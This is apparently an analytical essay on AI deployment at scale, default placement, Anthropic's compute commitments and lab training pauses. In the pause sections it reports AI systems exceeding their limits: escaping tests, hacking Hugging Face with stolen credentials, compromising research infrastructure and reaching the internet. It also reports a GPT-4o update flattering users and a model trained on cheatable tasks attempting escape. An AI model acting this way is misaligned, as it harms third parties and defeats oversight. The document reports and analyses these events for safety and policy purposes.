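| Meta AI | Icon and search bar in WhatsApp and other Meta apps | 1 billion a month | Zuckerberg, May 2025 |
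| Microsoft Copilot | Button in Windows and Office, often with a paid licence | Over 150 million a month | Nadella, October 2025 |
| ChatGPT | Mostly a website or app that people choose | 1.2 billion a week | OpenAI, September 2026 |

The distinction between choosing to use AI and receiving it automatically is becoming less clear at Google. Searchers originally had to select AI Mode, but by October 2026 Google was merging it with AI Overviews and traditional Search, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. The Gemini app, which people open deliberately, has also grown quickly from the 750 million monthly users reported in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*.

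### Rare failures at full scale

Suppose a model gives two billion answers a day, and one in a million is seriously harmful, such as recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine. That would be 2,000 harmful answers a day, or about one every 43 seconds. In an app that gives two million answers a day, the same model would give two harmful answers a day.

A small pilot could easily miss this fault. If each answer has a probability p of being harmful, the chance that at least one of n answers is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test finds no harmful answers, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. The table applies both formulas to the example.

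| Answers in the test | Chance of seeing at least one harmful answer | Highest rate a clean test leaves plausible | Harmful answers a day at that rate, at full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 30 per million | 60,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 3 per million | 6,000 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 per million | 2,000 |
| 20 million | Almost 100% | 0.15 per million | 300 |

These figures are optimistic because they hold only if testers recognise every harmful answer and such answers occur at random. In practice, harmful answers cluster. An English-language pilot will miss a fault that appears only in Hindi, and a pilot run when there is no election will miss one that appears only during elections, however many answers the testers read.

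Failures are also correlated when users share a model, meaning that they tend to affect many people at once. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same medical question, and any given model has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. If they all use one model that answers consistently, there is a 99% chance that nobody is misled and a 1% chance that everybody is. If they split evenly among ten models that make mistakes independently, the average number misled is still ten, but the chance that all 1,000 are misled is practically zero. Anyone who checks a second model will also probably discover the mistake. A shared model also helps attackers, because a trick that defeats its safeguards for one user will probably work for the rest.

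Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that apparently different products may depend on the same underlying supplier, though his review does not measure how often. Microsoft has built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so a fault in a shared model could reach users of both Copilot and ChatGPT, even though neither company owns the other. Models from different developers can also share mistakes if they were trained on the same web pages.

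### What a large service offers to safety

A firm with billions of users can run a much better pilot than a small lab. In a staged rollout, it gives the new model to a small share of users and expands only if nothing goes wrong. In the example, 1% of the two billion daily answers is 20 million, of which about 20 would be harmful. If staff needed four days to find and fix the fault, people would receive about 80 harmful answers instead of 8,000. The other 99% of users serve as a comparison group.

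The choice of early users affects what a staged rollout can reveal. Google plans to release Gemini 4 Carbon, which Pichai calls Google's strongest model, to selected cybersecurity experts first. These experts are well placed to judge whether it helps hackers, but they will probably learn little about how it answers frightened teenagers.

Large services also collect telemetry, automatic records of how people use a product. A sudden rise in complaints or repeated questions can alert engineers within hours. Telemetry is much worse at finding convincing errors, because a person who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

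If a model runs on the firm's own servers or rented ones, engineers can withdraw it from everyone by restoring the previous version, but they can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded. Pichai says people have downloaded Google's open Gemma models more than 900 million times. Google can publish a corrected Gemma, but it can't delete the old copies. Withdrawing a model therefore depends on keeping the weights on servers the developer controls, which OpenAI and Anthropic also do.

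The older technology firms have a clearer advantage in their existing staff. Google and Meta have long employed people to deal with fraud, spam and child abuse in many languages, whereas a young lab has to build such teams as it grows. That advantage shrinks if a firm reassigns those people, as Google did with some of its Trust and Safety staff after ChatGPT appeared.

### AI Overviews, May 2024

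Google had tested AI summaries in Search for about a year with volunteers, who used them billions of times. On 14 May 2024 it began showing the summaries, now called AI Overviews, to everyone in the United States. It expected to reach hundreds of millions of people that week.

Within days users were sharing absurd answers. One recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza, and another advised eating rocks. In an explanation published on 30 May, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said that the glue advice came from an online forum and the rock advice from a satirical article that another website had republished. Hardly anyone had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so there was little serious material for the system to summarise. Reid acknowledged that testing could not match millions of people trying new searches.

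By then, 16 days after the launch, Google had made more than a dozen changes. It limited the use of satire and forum posts, improved the detection of nonsensical questions, and showed the summaries less often where they had been unhelpful. It left the feature running. By October more than a billion people a month were using it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*.

Reid also said that AI Overviews had violated Google's content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries where they appeared. At two billion answers a day, that rate would mean up to about 290 violations daily. The number of harmful answers could be higher, because an answer can be wrong without breaking a content policy and many people may ask the same query.

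### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI had a similar experience a year later, though it didn't own a search engine. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people excessively and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI, its routine tests had looked good, and a small group of users had liked the new version in a trial. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it anyway. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about a day later.

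A bigger trial might not have helped here, because the fault was common and users' approval concealed it. OpenAI needed to test for something different, which it could have done with any number of users.

### What default placement adds

The GPT-4o episode is strong evidence that a faulty model can reach hundreds of millions of people almost at once without vertical integration. A developer with a hugely popular app can replace the model for every user, whether it rents or owns its servers. OpenAI withdrew its update faster than Google repaired AI Overviews, though restoring an old model is easier than correcting a new feature.

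Default placement matters most when a product is new. ChatGPT took almost four years to reach 1.2 billion weekly users. AI Overviews was available to hundreds of millions of people in its first week, though they had not asked for it. Some of them presumably trusted its summaries as much as ordinary search results, while people who seek out a chatbot may know more about its mistakes.

An integrated firm can also keep other models out of the places where it puts its own. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity were all once available through WhatsApp business accounts. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose assistants from the business service, with immediate effect for newcomers and from 15 January 2026 for those already there. WhatsApp users could still open other chatbots elsewhere, but Meta AI was the only assistant left inside the app, so people who used an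 assistant there were likely to encounter the same errors.

The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 and sent Meta formal objections in February. In March, Meta readmitted rival AI chatbots to WhatsApp for a fee, which the Commission thought had the same effect as the ban, according to Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?*. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) describes this as the first such interim measure since 2019. Chan's *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and that Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Türkiye's competition authority has imposed a similar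 measure.

Meta argued that WhatsApp is not a key channel for chatbots because people can find them through app stores, websites and devices, according to AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots*. ChatGPT's size supports this argument for OpenAI, but less so for an unknown new company, which was the Commission's particular concern. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's claim that rivals did not need access. ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in July, according to t3n's *ChatGPT zurück auf Whatsapp* (2026), so even OpenAI apparently thought the channel was worth having.

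Meta's earlier openness helped the Commission. Under EU law, a dominant firm is easier to challenge if it withdraws access than if it never gave it, because rivals who were never given access generally have to show that it is indispensable. This may lead other firms to keep their apps closed from the start.

Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, justified the order by saying that damage in AI markets "can happen quickly", but the order came nearly eight months after Meta changed its terms. A regulator worried about a dangerous model would have far less time, since AI Overviews reached its first mass audience within a week. To act before most of the exposure, the regulator would need to know about a default launch in advance or have the power to require a staged start. However, default distribution makes a late order unusually effective, because one company can remove a model from every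 user's search page or chat list, provided it runs that model on servers it controls.

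## Does compute already paid for push firms to keep training?

Economists teach that a "sunk" cost, one that nobody can recover, should not affect a rational decision. A developer that withdraws a model still has to pay for the machines that ran it, which can seem like a reason to keep them busy, including with training, but the developer owes that money either way. Suppose a lab has spent $10 billion on computing capacity and then finds that its next training run would earn $2 billion but expose it to $3 billion of expected losses. The lab would be $1 billion better off if it stopped, even if the capacity had cost $100 billion.

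The argument is sound, but it applies only to money already spent. Having the capacity also changes the lab's future costs and revenue, which should factor into the decision.

### How a past payment changes the next decision

Suppose a training run needs machines that cost $100 million to rent and use $10 million of electricity. A lab that has not yet rented them will start the run only if it expects to gain more than $110 million. A lab that already owns the machines needs to gain only more than $10 million. A customer with a take-or-pay contract that includes electricity pays nothing extra until its use reaches the contract's minimum, so almost any gain justifies the run. Prepaid capacity therefore makes some runs worthwhile that would not have justified buying it.

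The threshold rises again if the machines have another use. If the owner could earn $80 million, after paying for electricity, by using them to answer customers' requests, training has to bring in more than $90 million. Paid-for compute therefore favours training less when a firm has other profitable uses for its chips.

Leaving accelerators idle is also expensive, because they lose value quickly as newer ones do more work for the same money. If a chip has a useful life of five years, an idle month wastes a sixtieth of it, and the early months are worth the most. The firm cannot recover that time after a pause.

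Firms also need cash to pay their debts and leases. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. Under an earlier agreement, Anthropic can cover some lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. The standard interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, which would add $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. A pause in training that reduced sales far enough could therefore make Anthropic's existing equipment more expensive.

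Managers and investors may also want a return on the compute. An executive who signed a huge contract may prefer using the capacity to admitting that the company bought too much, which is an example of the sunk cost fallacy. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

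### Capacity as a commitment to compete

Irreversible spending can also help a firm by discouraging rivals. The economist Avinash Dixit showed this in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, a 1980 paper about an established firm that builds capacity before a rival decides whether to enter its market.

Suppose the price of a product is 130 minus the number of units that an established firm and its rival sell in total. Each unit of capacity costs 30 to build and 10 to run. If both firms build capacity only as they need it, each sells 30 units at a price of 70 and makes a profit of 900. But if the established firm has already paid for 50 units of capacity, another sale costs it only 10, so it will sell all 50. The rival's best response is to sell 20, and the price falls to 60. The established firm now earns 1,000 after paying for its capacity, and the rival earns 400. If entering the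 market costs the rival 500, it will stay out.

This works only if the established firm cannot undo its investment. If it could return unused capacity for a refund, it would go back to selling 30 units after the rival entered, and the rival would know this.

Anthropic's largest contracts are similarly hard to cancel, and rivals have been able to read about them since its listing. But the firms in Dixit's model sell a finished product, so his result implies that an AI lab with a lot of prepaid capacity will sell more inference, perhaps at lower prices. It implies little about training. The model also assumes that one firm moves first, whereas Google, Amazon, Meta and the independent labs have all been adding capacity at once. Their commitments may simply give each of them a reason to compete harder.

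### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The best-known figures come from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that the company expected to pay at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft over seven to ten years. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, Anthropic must pay these sums "regardless of actual usage".

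The minimums have since grown. Tom's Hardware found $44.9 billion for Microsoft in the public filing of 26 October. By the amended filing of 2 November, Google's minimum had reached $121.3 billion, while Amazon's had not changed, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). That filing was also the first to give Anthropic's own total, $895.4 billion committed to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after 30 September. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* gives the same total. Another amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion and the first year's payments to $70.7 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

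Earlier totals were much lower, partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts and partly because journalists counted different things. The October filing left the total blank, so journalists had to add up the individual deals. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives one such estimate, which the table compares with the others.

| Total | Where it appears | What it counts |
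|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi | Cloud agreements in a draft prospectus |
| $518 billion | Reuters | Deals with six partners in a confidential draft, including chip leases |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | At least $475 billion of cloud contracts in the October filing, plus chip leases |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | Every deal named in the October filing, mixing minimums, maximums and estimates |
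| $895.4 billion | Radar Digital | Anthropic's total on 2 November, with payments up to 2045 |
| $900.9 billion | Observer | Anthropic's total on 10 November |

The draft's amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, which are all hard to cancel, add up to about $414 billion of the $518 billion. The rest is up to $84.5 billion for xAI, mostly cancellable on 90 days' notice, and about $20 billion for AMD. That $414 billion is 80% of the total, which matches the share that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

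The official total also includes both firm and conditional promises. Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion comes from agreements that a party has a right to terminate or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding finance or a site. That leaves about $682 billion on firmer terms. But the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of payments under agreements without a fixed value.

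### A day's bills and a day's revenue

Spread evenly over a year, $69.8 billion is about $191 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. If revenue stayed at that level, the company would owe its suppliers slightly more than it received from customers, even before paying its employees.

But Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters, and a further rise of 4% would close the gap. Nearly all of the first-year payments are also firm, since only about $4.3 billion of them comes under the conditional or terminable agreements.

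The comparison omits the fee that cloud companies keep on the Claude sales they handle and the short-term compute that Anthropic buys on top of its commitments. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on this extra compute and on accounting expenses that did not immediately use cash.

The comparison also ignores savings. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal. It then raised about $105 billion before fees from its listing and a private share sale.

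The bills will get bigger, though. Anthropic expects to pay about $447.5 billion of the $895.4 billion by the end of 2030. After the first year, the payments would average $116 billion a year, or $318 million a day. Even with no revenue, its savings and the new money would cover these payments for more than two years if it had no other costs. Anthropic could therefore still pay its suppliers during a short pause in training.

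The danger is further off and depends on customers, who have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage-based sales, and many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that at the end of June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It has been offering discounts to customers who accept minimum payments over several years, which would pass some of its risk on to them.

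Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that a lab has to arrange capacity years before it knows what the capacity will earn. If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of its expectations, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports. If it has done so, it should be able to survive a period of weak sales. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because they do not know what growth the low case assumes.

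### Do contracts bind more tightly than ownership?

The five hyperscalers spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2.5 billion a day. They can't return a finished data centre to the builders, and most of them also need outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, and in October Radar Digital reported that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in a share offering. Investors will expect the new machines to earn money.

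But those machines don't have to train frontier models. If Google stopped training Gemini's successor, it could rent more chips to outside customers. Meta could move chips back to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. In the earlier example, such firms have an alternative worth $80 million, so training has to be worth more to justify continuing than it would if the chips had no other use.

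SpaceX rents spare capacity at Colossus to Anthropic and Google, so it did not need to train a bigger Grok to earn money from the data center. SpaceX stated in its listing documents that it had enough compute for both its own models and its tenants, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. This is good evidence that owning spare compute need not push a firm into training, although renting it out made SpaceX's chips available to two other frontier developers.

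Anthropic has fewer alternatives. It can use a machine for research or for serving Claude, but it has no search engine or established cloud business to use spare capacity. It could try to re-lease equipment, but Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA, cited by UA.News, thinks Google's TPUs are riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies are set up to use them. A customer that owes a minimum payment also saves nothing by leaving machines idle, whereas an owner saves on electricity.

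OpenAI has also depended heavily on one supplier, Microsoft. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a financial statement made public by the journalist Ed Zitron. The statement shows that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and paid close to half of that to Microsoft. This figure alone doesn't show how much OpenAI would have owed if it had used less compute.

Long contracts with Google, Amazon and Broadcom therefore probably bind Anthropic at least as tightly as ownership binds Google. The SpaceX agreements bind it less tightly, because after the initial periods Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice, which is easier than selling a data centre. Anthropic's suppliers might also agree to easier terms in a crisis. Broadcom, for example, has guaranteed part of the value of the equipment in the $63 billion deal and could lose up to about $43 billion if Anthropic failed to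 pay, so it would have a strong reason to renegotiate before that happened.

Integrated firms and independent labs differ more clearly in what happens if they build too much. An integrated firm can cover the loss from its other businesses, while an independent lab may need to be rescued. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash unless regulators act first. An independent lab's managers therefore have more reason to fear a fall in revenue, even if their contracts are no stricter than an owner's obligations.

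### Selling answers or training the next model

A firm can keep its chips busy by answering customers' requests instead of training models. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of how it divides its compute. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware, which treats the cost of revenue as the cost of serving paying customers.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
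| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

The share of Anthropic's compute bill that went to training, research and internal use rose from about half to two thirds. Anthropic does not publish how it splits the bill between training, research and serving, so the split is uncertain. Kahn puts compute for research and development at $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but this is more than the company's whole compute bill and probably includes other research costs.

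Anthropic says it manages its compute as one shared resource and has consistently had more demand than it could serve. If both statements are right, training competes with paying customers for the same machines. In the first half of 2026, the company earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving. If it had moved a tenth of its research compute to customers and earned money at the same rate, its revenue would have risen by about $4 billion, or a quarter. The gain would probably have been smaller, because the extra customers might have paid less and some machines might not have suited the work, but a lab concerned only with covering its near-term costs would still train less and sell more.

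Anthropic nevertheless spent most of its compute on research, presumably because it expects newer models to bring in more money later. Its customers can switch easily, so today's revenue depends on Claude staying competitive with rival models. Third-quarter results offer some support for this. Quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%, and thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Claude models were less impressive than OpenAI's, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months.

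Long contracts therefore encourage training mainly because a lab will need revenue in later years to pay for them. Anthropic has to pay far more in 2029 than in 2026, and it is unlikely to earn that money with the models it sells now. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A lab that had bought no capacity in advance would face the same competition, but it could rent fewer machines if sales were weak.

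Training can still be delayed despite this pressure. Radar Digital reported in October that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model. The company's large minimum commitments did not prevent the delay, whatever its cause. When Anthropic listed in November, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to give in to business pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he argued the listing had strengthened the company's finances and therefore its resolve.

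The extra cash makes a pause easier to afford, but it came from investors who valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion and presumably expect rapid growth. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

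## Does a pause by one lab mean more if it owns its compute?

How a lab's chips are used after it stops training largely determines whether a unilateral pause, one that does not depend on other labs stopping too, slows frontier AI as a whole or only that lab. Owning the chips seems to help, because an owner can keep them from competitors. If a lab rents its chips and gives them up, the cloud company can rent them to someone else. But labs that rent don't always give up their chips, and owners sometimes rent theirs out.

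### What stops, and what the chips do next

A developer can pause one training run, a whole class of training, the use of a model inside the company, or a public release. These pauses free very different amounts of compute. Delaying pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset, frees a large block of chips for weeks. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Suspending only the riskiest of those tasks may free few chips. Holding back a release frees no training chips, and it can speed up training if the lab uses the machines it had set aside for customers to train its next model.

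The lab can leave the freed chips idle, despite the cost, or use them to serve customers, do safety research or train a different model. It can also let a rival use them. If a pause frees X units of compute and a share L goes to rivals' training, total frontier training compute falls by X(1 − L). Suppose X is 0.9 million H100-equivalents, a little under half of what Google DeepMind probably had at the end of 2025. Frontier training compute then falls by only 0.18 million if L is 0.8, and by the full 0.9 million if L is zero.

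The formula assumes that rivals could not have found the same chips elsewhere, which is reasonable only while chips are scarce. It leaves out customers who move from the paused lab to its rivals, giving the rivals more money to spend on compute. It also leaves out the possibility that a run that starts six weeks late may catch up if the lab later gives it more machines.

| Position of the lab that pauses | Who decides what the freed chips do | Likely value of L |
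|---|---|---|
| Owner that keeps its chips | The lab | Zero |
| Owner that rents out spare chips | The tenant, once the lab has signed a lease | High if the tenant is a frontier lab |
| Tenant with a take-or-pay contract | The lab, until the contract ends | Zero if the lab holds on to the capacity |
| Tenant renting on demand | The cloud company | High when chips are scarce |

A lab that must pay for rented machines whether or not it uses them can leave them idle or use them for other work, as an owner can, unless the contract lets the supplier resell unused hours.

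### SpaceX and its tenant

A lab that owns its chips may prefer to rent them to a competitor, as SpaceX has done. Forlini reports that between May and October 2026, SpaceX agreed to deals that give Anthropic access to up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. SpaceX had spare machines and was not pausing Grok for safety reasons, but a safety pause would free up more machines, and Anthropic would still be willing to rent them.

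Suppose SpaceX stopped training Grok and rented the freed 0.9 million H100-equivalents to Anthropic. Suppose also that Anthropic put two thirds of them into frontier training, roughly the share of its compute spending that already goes to training, research and internal use. L would then be about 0.67. The compute used for frontier training would fall by only 0.3 million H100-equivalents, because Anthropic would be using the other 0.6 million to train its own models.

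If Anthropic paused instead, it could keep paying SpaceX and keep other developers from using the chips, although it owns none of them. But from early 2027 SpaceX can cancel at short notice and use the chips for Grok or rent them to another tenant. Anthropic's firmer contracts with Google and Amazon would let it hold back capacity for years. Control of the capacity therefore matters more than legal title, though an owner's control doesn't end when a contract does.

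The type of integrated firm also matters. If Meta moved its freed chips to its recommendation systems, L would be zero. If Google rented its freed chips to cloud customers, Anthropic could easily end up using them to train Claude.

### OpenAI's pauses, July to October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services that Fortune (2026) does not name. The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

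On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the software service that its training runs used, after discovering that agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had also compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made the pause public on 18 August, after it had ended.

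By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments and stopped much of the work on it until staff had moved that work there, starting with safety research. The company also delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experiments when it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September.

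The third interruption began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of them 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. In late September it also halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

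### Anthropic's pauses in the summer and in November

Anthropic's summer pause also followed break-ins during cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems because an outside company had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a test where it was supposed to have internet access.

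Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are practice tasks with rules for scoring the results, for several weeks while it built software to detect and block a model's attempts to escape. Most RL had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still awaited manual review.

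On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He said Anthropic would extend it if security was still unsatisfactory in January.

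Anthropic has also suspended the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length and end |
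|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Hugging Face attack | RL on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | The attack and Astra's hacking abilities | Largest planned RL run; much Astra work | Large run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Research model reached the internet | RL and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised actions in cybersecurity tests | Outside tests; higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks; most RL resumed by 31 August |
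| Anthropic, November | Higher safety standard, no incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, to January |

Neither company stopped all its research. Anthropic also kept releasing products, as Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, in the month when pretraining should have begun.

### Where the freed compute went

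The only known figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the number of chips doing RL with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the sample and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI reports that researchers found other uses for compute they could no longer devote to Astra.

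The formula therefore needs another term, S, for the share of freed compute that goes to the lab's own training of other frontier models. Total frontier training then falls by X(1 − L − S). With L at zero and S at 0.85, a pause that frees 0.9 million H100-equivalents reduces the total by just 0.135 million. OpenAI rents its data centres, so a tenant can clearly decide what its chips do next, but the chips may continue doing frontier work even if rivals don't get them. Some of the models that took Astra's place were presumably less capable, so the slowdown at the frontier was probably larger than the formula gives.

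The figures cover one week and only RL. During the earlier two-week pause, RL compute fell sharply, and most of the RL compute that Astra-class models still used went to testing safety and security improvements. OpenAI does not say what the rest of the chips did. Its new monitoring also uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference being monitored, so some capacity remains unavailable for training after a pause ends.

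Anthropic has given no comparable breakdown of its November delay. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would offset part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would now use the machines for later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Anthropic is also likely to use the machines to serve customers, given the unmet demand for Claude. There is no sign that either company let a rival use its freed chips.

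### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic once promised to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safety measures. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise and replaced it with published safety goals that it does not treat as commitments. gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that OpenAI and Google had published similar safety policies, but no other developer had promised to stop training, and the US government had not legislated. In gu-log's view, Anthropic no longer wanted to follow rules that bound nobody else.

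The company now distinguishes between pacing within one company, which it can do alone, and pacing across the field, which it says requires government and industry to coordinate. Some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that asked for more coordination. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz describes the letter as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown.

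In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up. But he rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The usual objection to a unilateral pause is that the lab falls behind without making anyone safer. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this with invented numbers. In the example, AI development has an 80% chance of going well if a careful lab leads it and 60% if a less careful one does, so a careful lab that stops by itself makes a bad outcome more likely. The argument works only if the lab is more careful than its rivals and would lose the lead by pausing. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could erase much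 of a lab's lead.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether a slowdown would help foreign rivals as much as people expect. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. A slowdown across all American labs would therefore leave Chinese labs with less to copy, but if only Anthropic paused, they could still learn from OpenAI and Google.

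Other critics think Anthropic is stopping too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a pause by one lab or one country could not provide enough time.

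Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) found in Anthropic's prospectus a policy of slowing down only with its rivals. The November delay was a modest exception. It lasted six weeks at one lab, far less than the industry-wide slowdown Amodei asks for, but no rival had to agree to it first.

### What a pause can achieve even if rivals continue

A lab can use a pause to find and repair faults, and the value of doing so does not depend on L. During OpenAI's September pause, teams of its agents tried to escape from their research environments. They found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on, so other organisations also benefited, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

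Similarly, Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments for about a month in the spring and found problems in more than 10% of them, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. To see how much such faults matter, its researchers trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that repairing the environments makes a model safer, but the experiment did not test whether a lab has to stop training to repair them.

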